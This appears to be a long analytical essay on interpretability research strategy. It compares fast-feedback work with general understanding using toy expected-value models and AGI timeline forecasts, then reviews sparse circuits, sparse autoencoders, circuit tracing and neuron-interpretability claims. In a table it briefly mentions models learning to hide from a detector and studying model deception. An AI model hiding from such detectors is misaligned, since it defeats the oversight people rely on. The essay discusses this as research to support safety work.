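*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), for example, describes an assistant made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the activations of the model under study into a short list of active concepts. The decoder receives only this list and has to predict the text that follows. For each training example, the researchers split a passage of web text into three consecutive segments, and the decoder learns by predicting the last one. This requires no labels, so the training data is nearly unlimited. The researchers then train the assistant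 further to answer people's questions about the model. Limiting the decoder to the concept list is meant to keep the answers tied to what the activations contain, and people can inspect the concepts on the list.

The decoder's predictions improved steadily during training, but the concepts' readability and coverage levelled off or declined unless the researchers added a term to the training objective that kept concepts from falling out of use. So the prediction task alone was not enough to produce concepts that people could use, which is another small example of Goodhart's law. The proposal's partial answer is to reward the assistant directly for helping people, for example by having it make claims that they can test.

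Gao wants people to understand networks, whereas in this approach the assistant would hold the complete understanding and people would get answers from it. Yogesh's worry about invented explanations applies with some force, because a fluent assistant can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, although a bottleneck that people can read gives some protection. One practical advantage over both of its rivals is that researchers can improve the approach by adding data and computing power. It would also let them keep the ambitious aim while measuring progress on tasks, which Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome.

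### Where evidence could settle the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much a person should mind the risk of accidentally doing harm. Much of the rest is about facts, and the table lists what each side expects and which observations would count as evidence.

| Question of fact | Advocates of fast feedback tend to expect | Advocates of general understanding tend to expect | Evidence that bears on it |
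|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a large network can people explain? | The main structure, with a long messy remainder | Steadily more, as methods pass stricter tests | How well a model performs when explanations replace its real activations, on models of increasing size |
| Do better scores on tests of understanding lead to useful tools? | Not reliably | Yes, in time | Comparisons of new methods with simple baselines on tasks outside interpretability |
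| Does knowing why a method works help people foresee its failure? | Sometimes, and partial knowledge is often enough | Yes, and more so as understanding deepens | Predictions of failure by people with and without a mechanistic explanation, checked on a new model |
| Will the first dangerous systems resemble current models? | Probably, if they come soon | Probably not | The designs and training methods of new leading models, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive |
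| Which results survive a change of architecture? | Mainly skills and a few long-lived topics | Knowledge of mechanisms | Old findings and methods tried again on new architectures |
| Does success on a proxy task predict success on the real problem? | Often, if researchers keep checking the proxy | Less often, especially once models learn to hide from a detector | The same task followed over several generations of models, and tests on models trained against a detector |
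| Can people identify valuable research in advance? | Well enough to drop most weak projects early | Poorly, for the largest breakthroughs | Records of whole research programmes, including those that failed |

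## How uncertainty about architectures and dates enters the decision

Researchers have to choose projects without knowing when the first dangerous AI systems will arrive or whether those systems will share the design of today's language models. A simple quantitative model shows which guesses matter most for that choice. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities precisely.

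Let *p* be the chance that the systems that matter share today's architecture. Let *r* be the rate of progress, meaning how much a unit of effort achieves, and *t* the share of that progress that survives a change of architecture. A unit of effort is worth *r* if the architecture stays the same and *rt* if it changes, so its expected value is

V = r[p + (1 − p)t]

Suppose fast-feedback work has r = 3 and t = 0.1. It moves quickly but loses 90% of its value when the architecture changes. General interpretability has r = 1 and t = 0.7. If p is 0.5, fast work is worth 1.65 per unit of effort and general work 0.85. The two are equal when

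3(0.1 + 0.9p) = 0.7 + 0.3p

which gives p ≈ 0.17. Fast work wins whenever *p* is higher than that, so someone would have to be more than 83% sure of a change in architecture to prefer general work.

This result depends heavily on fast work being three times as quick. With r = 1.5, the break-even value of *p* rises to about 0.52, and at even odds the two options are nearly equal (0.825 against 0.85). The two sides would probably disagree about *r*, because it measures progress towards safer AI, and a team with a poor proxy task can finish an experiment every week without making much progress.

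The share of fast work that survives matters just as much. If it were a fifth instead of a tenth, the first break-even value would fall from 0.17 to 0.05. If it were above about 0.23, fast work would be the better choice even if a change were certain, because three times 0.23 is about 0.7, the share that general work keeps. A researcher can therefore agree with Gao that AGI will look very different and still choose fast work if enough of its methods carry over, which experimenters can partly measure.

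### Splitting effort between the two

Taken literally, the formula puts all effort into whichever direction is ahead. That may be reasonable for one person's next project, but in a whole field the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest gains and later arrivals add less. A simple way to represent this is to make value proportional to the square root of effort, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If a fraction *x* of the effort goes to fast work and the rest to general work,

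total value = F√x + G√(1 − x)

where *F* and *G* are the values of *V* for fast and general work. At the best split, moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing, which happens when

x = F² / (F² + G²)

With p = 0.5 and the first set of numbers, *F* is 1.65 and *G* is 0.85, so about 79% of the effort should go to fast work. The other 21% should go to general work, even though it is worth only about half as much per unit. This split achieves roughly 12% more than putting everyone on fast work. If r is 1.5 for fast work, its best share falls to 49%.

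General work may also finish too late. If it has a 40% chance of finishing in time, and fast work always finishes in time, *G* falls to 0.34 and the best share for fast work rises from 79% to about 96%. Splitting the effort then gains only 2% over doing fast work alone. The effect is this large because the formula squares *G*, so a 40% chance of finishing in time cuts the weight on general work to 16% of what it was. With r = 1.5, the share for fast work rises from 49% to 85%.

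### What the model leaves out

The square root makes even a small amount of general work worthwhile, but general work might be useful only past a threshold. Gao's case rests partly on how much people would gain from full understanding, and half of a full understanding may be worth much less than half as much. Suppose general work achieves nothing until it receives 30% of the field's effort. The split of 79% to 21% then wastes the 21% and does worse than putting everyone on fast work. The best choice is to raise the general share to 30%, which gives a total of 1.85, compared with 1.65 for fast work alone. But if general work also has only a 40% chance of finishing in time, that total drops to 1.57, and fast work alone is better. Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is such a threshold, since a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5 was enough for a useful audit.

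The model also assumes that success is equally valuable whichever architecture arrives. A new architecture could leave people with fewer other safeguards, for example if it did most of its reasoning without writing it down. If success is three times as valuable in that case, the break-even *p* in the first example rises from 0.17 to about 0.38, and the best share for fast work falls from 79% to 61%. There are also reasons to adjust toward fast work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives extra weight to an early arrival of AGI, partly because experiments on today's models are then more likely to help.

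Fast work can also inform general work. For example, the DeepMind team learned more about sparse autoencoders from practical tasks than from improving reconstruction scores. If this is typical, even people who mainly want general understanding should do some fast work first, and a single fixed split between the two kinds of work can't represent that order. General work also helps fast work, as when Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders in an audit.

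### What current forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. All its authors forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

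The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AGI much later. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answer was 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their chances for each year gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

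The groups were forecasting different things, but that hardly explains a gap of two decades. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is easier than outperforming the top experts. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. These two conditions would make the panel's date somewhat later.

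Other forecasts fall in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

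To put these forecasts into the model, suppose that general work started now needs five years, so it finishes in late 2031. Each forecast then implies a chance that it finishes in time. It also affects *p*, because a later date leaves more time for the architecture to change. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no transformers or large language models. Some safety researchers had seen such a change coming. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), a summary of a research grant, states that the project did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the time, and the transformer appeared the following year. If one replacement happens every nine years on average, the chance that today's architecture lasts another *n* years is

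p = e^(−n/9)

A rate guessed from a single replacement is hardly evidence, but it is enough to show how the dates affect the answer.

| Forecast | Years to central date | Chance that general work finishes in time | *p* | Best share for fast work if its r = 3 | Best share for fast work if its r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | over 99% | 98% |
| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | 7 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 90% | 70% |
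| Ord | 12 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 72% | 39% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 24 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 34% | 11% |

The 0.2 in the first row is a guess, because the 2028 forecast only implies that the chance is below 35–65%. Raising the 0.2 to 0.5 would still leave fast work with 97% and 89%. The institute's row uses 2050 as the central date, although the experts gave a 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century.

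The best split differs greatly between the first row and the last. In the model, someone who finds both forecasts equally credible averages the value of each kind of work across the two forecasts, then chooses the split. For r = 3, this gives fast work a 93% share, compared with about 67% from averaging the two shares directly. The share is higher because fast work is worth much more if AGI comes next year (2.73 per unit) than if it comes in 2050 (0.49), so the early forecast has more effect on the split. With r = 1.5, the combined share is 77%.

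The credibility of the forecasts therefore matters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the 18 months up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output and employment by now. This record is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, though Todd mostly scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue, which may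 be weak evidence of when AI can replace professionals in every occupation.

The AI Futures Project's dates have been unstable, however. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 for AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The sharp change in November came mainly from one estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model had given less than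 a 4% chance of such a high figure by November. METR would not have been surprised by an overall multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so a better measurement could again move the forecast substantially.

Ord thinks people shouldn't pick a side between short and long timelines, because informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Averaging over the whole range also makes long projects look better than a single early date would. Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, a five-year interpretability project could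 still be the best choice if it was at least 25% more valuable than the alternative before accounting for this risk. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, its advantage would have to be several times larger.

### Working now or waiting

The last row of the table favours general work, but a date of 2050 would also leave plenty of time to do that work later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, analyses this choice. It argues that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may go to the wrong risk or the wrong solution. Early work may also be work that someone else would have done anyway, or that later tools would have made easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

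Ord also gave reasons to start some things early. Changing a field's course does more good the sooner it happens. Lasting improvements in skill are useful for longer if they are made early, and recruiting people early can multiply the labour available later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that people have to complete its stages in order, so adding more people later can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last effect, since business examples suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

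General interpretability arguably has several of these advantages. Its methods may have to go through many stages before they work on large models, and it trains people whose skills can be useful whatever AGI looks like. But fast-feedback work trains people too, and the difficulty of predicting later systems also hurts general work, because researchers may spend years on a general method that those systems don't need. Someone who expects a very different architecture decades from now therefore has more reason to invest in people and a few long-lived questions than to hurry to complete a particular method.

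Much also depends on when someone follows this advice. In 2014, Ord used surveys that put human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, and he recommended spending the next decade mostly on changing course, building skills and recruiting. That decade has passed, and several current forecasts put the critical systems within ten years. One commenter thought the advice undervalued direct research even in 2014, because people learn things from doing research that they can't learn from theorising about it, and because a field needs real results to attract researchers.

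Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added the effect of other people's work. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), he compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. If a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, he argued, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so an extra unit adds an amount proportional to one divided by that total. A problem with a near deadline will receive less work in total, which makes each unit of work on it more valuable. His formula can be written as

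value of early-case work / value of late-case work = (P₁/P₂) × (N₁/N₂) × (R₂/R₁)

The subscript 1 stands for the early case and 2 for the late case. *P* is the chance that each case happens, *N* is how well today's work fits the problem people will face, and *R* is the total effort each problem will receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

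Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work and that this growth continues until the deadline. In that model, the value of early-case work relative to late-case work depends only on the ratio of the early case's probability to the late case's, and on how many times more work people had already done on the late case. The median estimates were 0.22 and 3. Their product is 0.66, which makes late-case work about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early arrival.

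His estimates varied so much that they support almost no firm conclusion. Combining the lowest estimate of each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. But forecasts now make the early case more likely than they did then. If the early and late cases were now equally likely and his other estimates were unchanged, the two models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour early-case work. The other estimates have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety now.

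Preparing for AI to arrive early overlaps with fast-feedback work, but the two aren't the same. Cotton-Barratt expected that people preparing for early AI would have to make assumptions about what kind of AI it would be, while those preparing for later AI might prefer a more comprehensive approach. He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for the different cases instead of a single strategy for all of them. For interpretability, this would mean some teams assume today's architecture and use everything they know about it, while others try to rely on it as little as possible.

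A researcher could also wait until the architecture becomes clearer, and can estimate the value of that information with the value-of-information formula that Hullman applies to explanations. Suppose *p* = 0.5, fast work has *r* = 1.5, and the researcher expects an announcement that will move *p* to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If the researcher commits now, general work is the better choice, worth 0.85. After the announcement, the researcher could choose fast work if *p* is 0.9, worth 1.365, or general work if *p* is 0.1, worth 0.73. The average is about 1.05, which is 23% more than committing now. Sitting idle until the announcement would therefore be worthwhile if it took less than about 19% of the available time.

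With r = 3, the same announcement adds only 5%, because fast work is the better choice in the first case and nearly as good in the second. Waiting helps most when the choice is close and the news could change it. While they wait, researchers can usually do short projects on current models and learn skills they will need either way. A five-year project is harder to interrupt, so anyone starting one should ask what they might learn in the next few months that would change their mind.

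### Exploring without getting stuck

People who allocate effort under uncertainty have to balance exploiting the best option known so far against exploring others that might be better. Nanda and colleagues describe the choice between curiosity-driven and pragmatic research in these terms. They think working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one. Their two-week limit lets researchers explore many ideas, and they are happy for someone to spend years on one hard problem by trying one approach after another.

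*Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of structural biology laboratories that determine the three-dimensional structures of molecules, found that the laboratories considered what each trial could teach them when allocating resources. In simulations without this exploration, their output and citations fell substantially. These laboratories could tell whether they had found a structure. Interpretability researchers often lack such a clear test of success, and exploration produces less information when success is harder to recognise.

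The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt suggests a way to organise a single uncertain project in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He reports making little research progress for over a year before he adopted it and completing a project every four months on average afterwards, though he had changed other things too. If every part of a project has to succeed, he recommends starting with the parts that will reveal a failure soonest. If a part takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *q*, and failure is equally likely to show itself at any moment, its failure rate is

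λ = −ln(q) / T

For example, a general interpretability project might need training software that takes a year to build, with a 70% chance of success. It might also need its explanations to pass a stricter test, which researchers can try on a small model in two months with a 50% chance of success. The failure rates are about 0.03 and 0.35 per month, so the test should come first. If researchers built the software first and the explanations then failed, they would have wasted the year. Running the test first gives ambitious researchers fast feedback without changing their goal.

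Quick tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment usually rules out one version of an idea and gives little evidence about the others. He wants researchers to find out why it failed, and ideally to show that other versions would fail for the same reason. A two-week trial of a general method may be too short for that. If researchers drop a direction after each disappointing trial without understanding the cause, they may discard good ideas along with bad ones, and later teams may repeat the same work.

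### The field's best split and one person's choice

The shares in the model describe a whole field, so a person deciding what to do next needs to know what everyone else is doing. With square-root returns, an extra unit of effort adds F/(2√x) in fast work and G/(2√(1 − x)) in general work. In the first example, the best share for fast work was 79%. If 90% of researchers already did fast work, the next person would add 0.87 by joining them and 1.34 by doing general work. If the field were evenly divided, they would add 1.17 through fast work and 0.60 through general work.

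Nanda and colleagues' case for pragmatic work is about what one additional researcher should do, and it assumes that the field already has enough curiosity-driven work. That assumption could become false within a few years if enough people take the advice. It could also be true for interpretability but not for AI safety as a whole, where many people already work on current models in other ways. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs to decide which field to count and find a recent count of who is working on what in it.

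At the best split, an extra unit of effort adds the same amount in either direction, about 0.93 in the example, so the choice depends on personal differences. Someone who is even 10% more productive at general work would add more by doing it, although the model gives most of the field's effort to fast work. Access to unreleased models could favor fast work for a researcher inside an AI company, and a university researcher who can supervise a student for five years may be better placed for general work. Individuals also don't need to copy the field's proportions, because spending four days a week on one direction and one on the other might leave too little time to become good at the second.

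Specialising can be uncomfortable, because some researchers will be preparing for a future that never comes. Cotton-Barratt thought this discouraged people from working on unlikely but important cases, since their work would probably look foolish afterwards. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among the common mistakes. A funder who supports both directions can accept that some grants will prove useless. Researchers find it harder to accept this about five years of their own work, so funders who want people to work on the less likely cases may have to offer them longer contracts and judge them by how well they did the work.

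## How much of a network current methods can explain

The value of general interpretability research depends partly on how quickly it advances. Researchers can now explain a few simple behaviours of small, specially trained models almost completely. In large models, they can say what many individual parts respond to, but nobody can explain how a whole language model works. How much progress this represents depends on the test used to measure it.

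### Two ways to score an explanation

Gao proposes tests for features and tests for circuits. Both measure how well a model predicts text after researchers have replaced some of its activations. The usual metric is loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

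To test an explanation of a single feature or neuron, researchers take four steps:

1. They write down when the feature is active, for example "on opening quotation marks in code".
2. They give this description and some new text to another language model, which predicts how active the feature will be at each token.
3. They run the original model on the same text with the predicted values in place of the real ones.
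4. They compare the resulting loss with that of the untouched model, and with the loss when they switch the feature off.

The score is the share of the damage that the explanation repairs:

share repaired = (L_off − L_simulated) / (L_off − L_original)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, switching a feature off raises it to 2.10, and using values simulated from the feature's explanation lowers it to 2.04. The explanation then reverses 60% of the increase in loss. A plausible name for a feature can still score badly. "Mentions of dogs" doesn't specify how strongly the feature should respond to "puppy" or "kennel", and later layers may depend on the difference. Replacing many features at once is even harder, because small errors add up.

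To test a proposed circuit, researchers remove everything else:

1. They choose a behaviour and record each component's average activation over many texts.
2. They freeze every component outside the circuit at its average, so that it carries no information about the current input, and check whether the behaviour survives.
3. They then freeze only the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears.

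The choice of texts to average over affects the result. In the 2022 work on completing sentences with the right name, researchers averaged over sentences written for the task. That average retains whatever the sentences have in common, such as the presence of two names, so components outside the circuit can still supply that information. OpenAI's newer work averages over the model's general training text, which removes most of that shared information.

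Freezing components shows which parts of a network matter. Causal scrubbing also tests whether researchers have described those parts correctly. If researchers think a neuron records only whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, they can replace its activation with one from a different program that has the same kind of mark. If the model's behaviour changes, the neuron must carry information missing from their description.

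Gao admits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. A high score on a weaker test therefore does not show how far a method is from a full explanation.

### Small circuits in models built to be read

The circuits in OpenAI's sparse models have about half a dozen channels and neurons, while the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification (the name-completion task) has over two dozen whole attention heads. To make the sparse models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. So few connections leave little room for a neuron to mix concepts or for one concept to be spread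 over many places.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a pruning procedure to search for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in ordinary dense models with similar overall loss.

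One circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early layer contains one neuron that is active on any quotation mark and another whose sign shows which kind it is. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task.

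Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over the preceding text. A later head uses a high average to identify a list nested inside another. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite mistake. This is good evidence, though only from a very small task, for Gao's claim that people who know why something works can foresee when it will fail.

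In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they picked ones that looked simple. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt anyone could trace it without examples of the task. Gao says neurons chosen at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. The team also did not use full causal scrubbing, though they consider some version of it necessary for full confidence.

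A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), moves from selected circuits towards the whole network. It finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one by one, far more than in dense models. This helps cover more of the network, but a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

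The bigger obstacle is that OpenAI's team has to train new models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the team has had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To study existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which kind of quotation mark to use and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind. The effect was weaker on a second task. Gao and colleagues would like to use bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, without having to explain everything a large model does.

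### What the tools for large models leave out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on large existing models, but they lose information. Researchers measure this by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at one layer, with the best SAEs of the time, left a model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Anyone studying circuits of SAE features has to insert SAEs at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

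Many papers reported much better-looking numbers because they compared the SAE with switching the layer off. For example, if the loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the layer off and 2.4 with the SAE, the SAE "recovers" 95% of the loss. But the remaining difference of 0.4 might separate two generations of models. Gao agreed that such scores are misleading and that lost computing power is a better measure. Nanda did too in principle, but pointed out that researchers rarely know the right curve for converting loss into computing power.

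A larger dictionary reduces the error without removing it. The training objective still penalizes every active feature, so it can favor leaving out something rare or faint over representing it. Some of the new entries are also wasted. Barez and colleagues list several ways this happens, including entries that never become active, duplicate entries, and general features that split into many narrow ones. An SAE also assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, so it can only approximate anything the model represents in another form. Even a dictionary with a small remaining error may miss many features. Bushnaq writes that one could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

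Anthropic's circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. For a given prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and graph the main steps. The method works on commercial models and has produced graphs for a wide variety of behaviours, which no sparse-circuit method can do. Gao describes it as giving up some rigour for scale.

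The graphs cover only part of what the model does. According to Gao and colleagues, the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to the positions they do, and its estimates of connections that hold across all prompts are quite noisy. Researchers therefore need a new graph for each prompt, and a correct graph for one question may not apply when someone rephrases it. Later work traced some attention patterns to features, but usually still didn't find a simple circuit. The graphs also describe a replacement network, so they may partly reflect how people built that network.

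### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Even small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not fully understood one with 432, despite substantial effort.

ARC wants an explanation of a network to be a calculation, starting from the weights, of how accurate the network is. It judges the calculation by whether it gets closer to the network's true accuracy than running the network on random examples and counting mistakes, given the same amount of computing. ARC's stricter rule for full understanding is that the explanation's assumptions and everything it leaves unexplained, measured in bits, must add up to no more than the amount of selection that training applied to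 the weights.

One family of networks takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and takes two numbers. ARC's researchers divided this network's possible inputs into regions where the output follows a linear formula, and used these to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by counting mistakes would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

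The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking regions one by one is infeasible, so the researchers looked for features. They found, for example, that several neurons track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number. They used this idea to build a slightly larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't combine their findings into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that was as good as sampling.

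Many useful explanations would fail this test, since a mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it breaks down. ARC demands this much because, as Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the centre hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour too rare to appear in testing, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. An explanation that covers only the usual cases would be of little use for this.

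### Goodfire's case that neurons are already readable

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence for superposition, the idea that made SAEs seem necessary. He argues that they can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

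The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

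When he first studied InceptionV1, he could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. He later retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed, without changing its size or training data, and finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that would be expected if networks combined them when they ran out of neurons. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

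The size experiment is the strongest part of the case because it tests a prediction of superposition. But it covers only image classifiers, and there is counterevidence even for InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how SAEs trained on the network's early layers revealed curve detectors that weren't visible in single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. An overflow in the late layers doesn't explain these early-layer detectors.

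Part of the confusion comes from treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways in which a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. For example, a network may have room for all its features at exact right angles to each other, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons. A neuron that responds to several things therefore doesn't prove superposition. Similarly, interpretable neurons don't rule out further features in combinations of neurons. Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question.

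For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. It examines neuron "poles", each being either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

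The jump from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress, because the two projects used different models, tools and definitions. Splitting each neuron into two poles makes it more likely that each pole will be counted as having a single function, and so does treating an offshoot as part of the main function. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as one function that developed over time, though a stricter judge might count two. He says the percentage depends on where one draws such lines and how far one looks into weak activations, and that he included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one.

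Some errors push the estimate the other way. The tool he used judged context only by the text before a token, so it sometimes reported that a neuron had unrelated functions when it did not. For a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, many of these supposedly unrelated functions were the neuron detecting that "boat" came next.

### Tests of the neuron claim

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that heavily outweighs the others.

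If cutting training computation to a tenth raises loss by about 12%, a 2.9% rise would be like losing a little under half of the computation. That is much less than Bushnaq's estimate for a single SAE. The comparison somewhat favors neurons, because the remaining neurons keep their exact values, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct every value.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the simulation test, the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. This comes close to the first of Gao's measures, though it applies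 only where the neuron is strongly active.

At the end of November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the neuron labels for a single token of the largest model.

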